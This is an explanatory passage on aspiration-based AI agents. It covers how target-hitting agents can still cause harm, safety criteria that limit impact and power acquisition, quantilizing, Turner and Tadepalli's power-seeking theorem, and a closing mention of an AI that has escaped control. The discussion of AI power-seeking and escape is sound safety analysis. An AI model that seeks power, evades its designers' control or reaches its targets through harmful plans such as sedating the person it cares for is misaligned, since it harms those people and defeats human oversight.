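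An agent can hit a target exactly and still do harm. If told to return the world's average temperature to its pre-industrial level, it could toss a weighted coin to decide between causing an ice age and causing runaway warming. If the old man's carer has to keep his average welfare score at 6, it could do so exactly by sedating him on 57 percent of days and making routine visits on the rest, or by alternating between sitting with him and arranging family visits.

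The designers argue that a target leaves an agent many acceptable plans, while a maximizer usually has only one or a few. They want to use this freedom to choose the safest plan by explicit criteria, such as how much the agent changes its surroundings, how unusual its behavior is, and how much power it acquires. A limit on how far the carer may reduce what the old man can do for himself would rule out the sedation. Power is difficult to measure because an agent can't count every situation it could bring about, but the designers think approximations may be good enough. They also object that quantilizing over whole plans soon becomes impossible to compute, because the number of plans grows exponentially.

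One of these designers doubted Turner's claim that every scheme based on expected utility tends to produce power-seeking, and suspected that his argument rests on an unstated assumption that plans are chosen at random. Turner and Tadepalli prove the claim for any decision rule, random or not, that depends only on the options' expected utilities. Their theorem doesn't cover an agent that also rejects plans because they would give it too much power, since that agent's choices depend on more than expected utility.

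Explicit criteria seem the better protection against dangers designers can name, such as an AI gaining power. They do less about harms nobody thought to list, such as reading a man's letters aloud to his neighbors. Human carers hardly ever do this, so a human base distribution would keep it rare. Designers could use both methods by quantilizing over human care and rejecting any plan that gives the AI lasting control.

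Someone has to build the restraint into the AI. Under the proposal for aspiration-based agents, people would write the decision rule by hand and keep it separate from what the system learns. That rules out an AI that is a single large network. An AI that has already escaped would follow whatever rule its training happened to produce.
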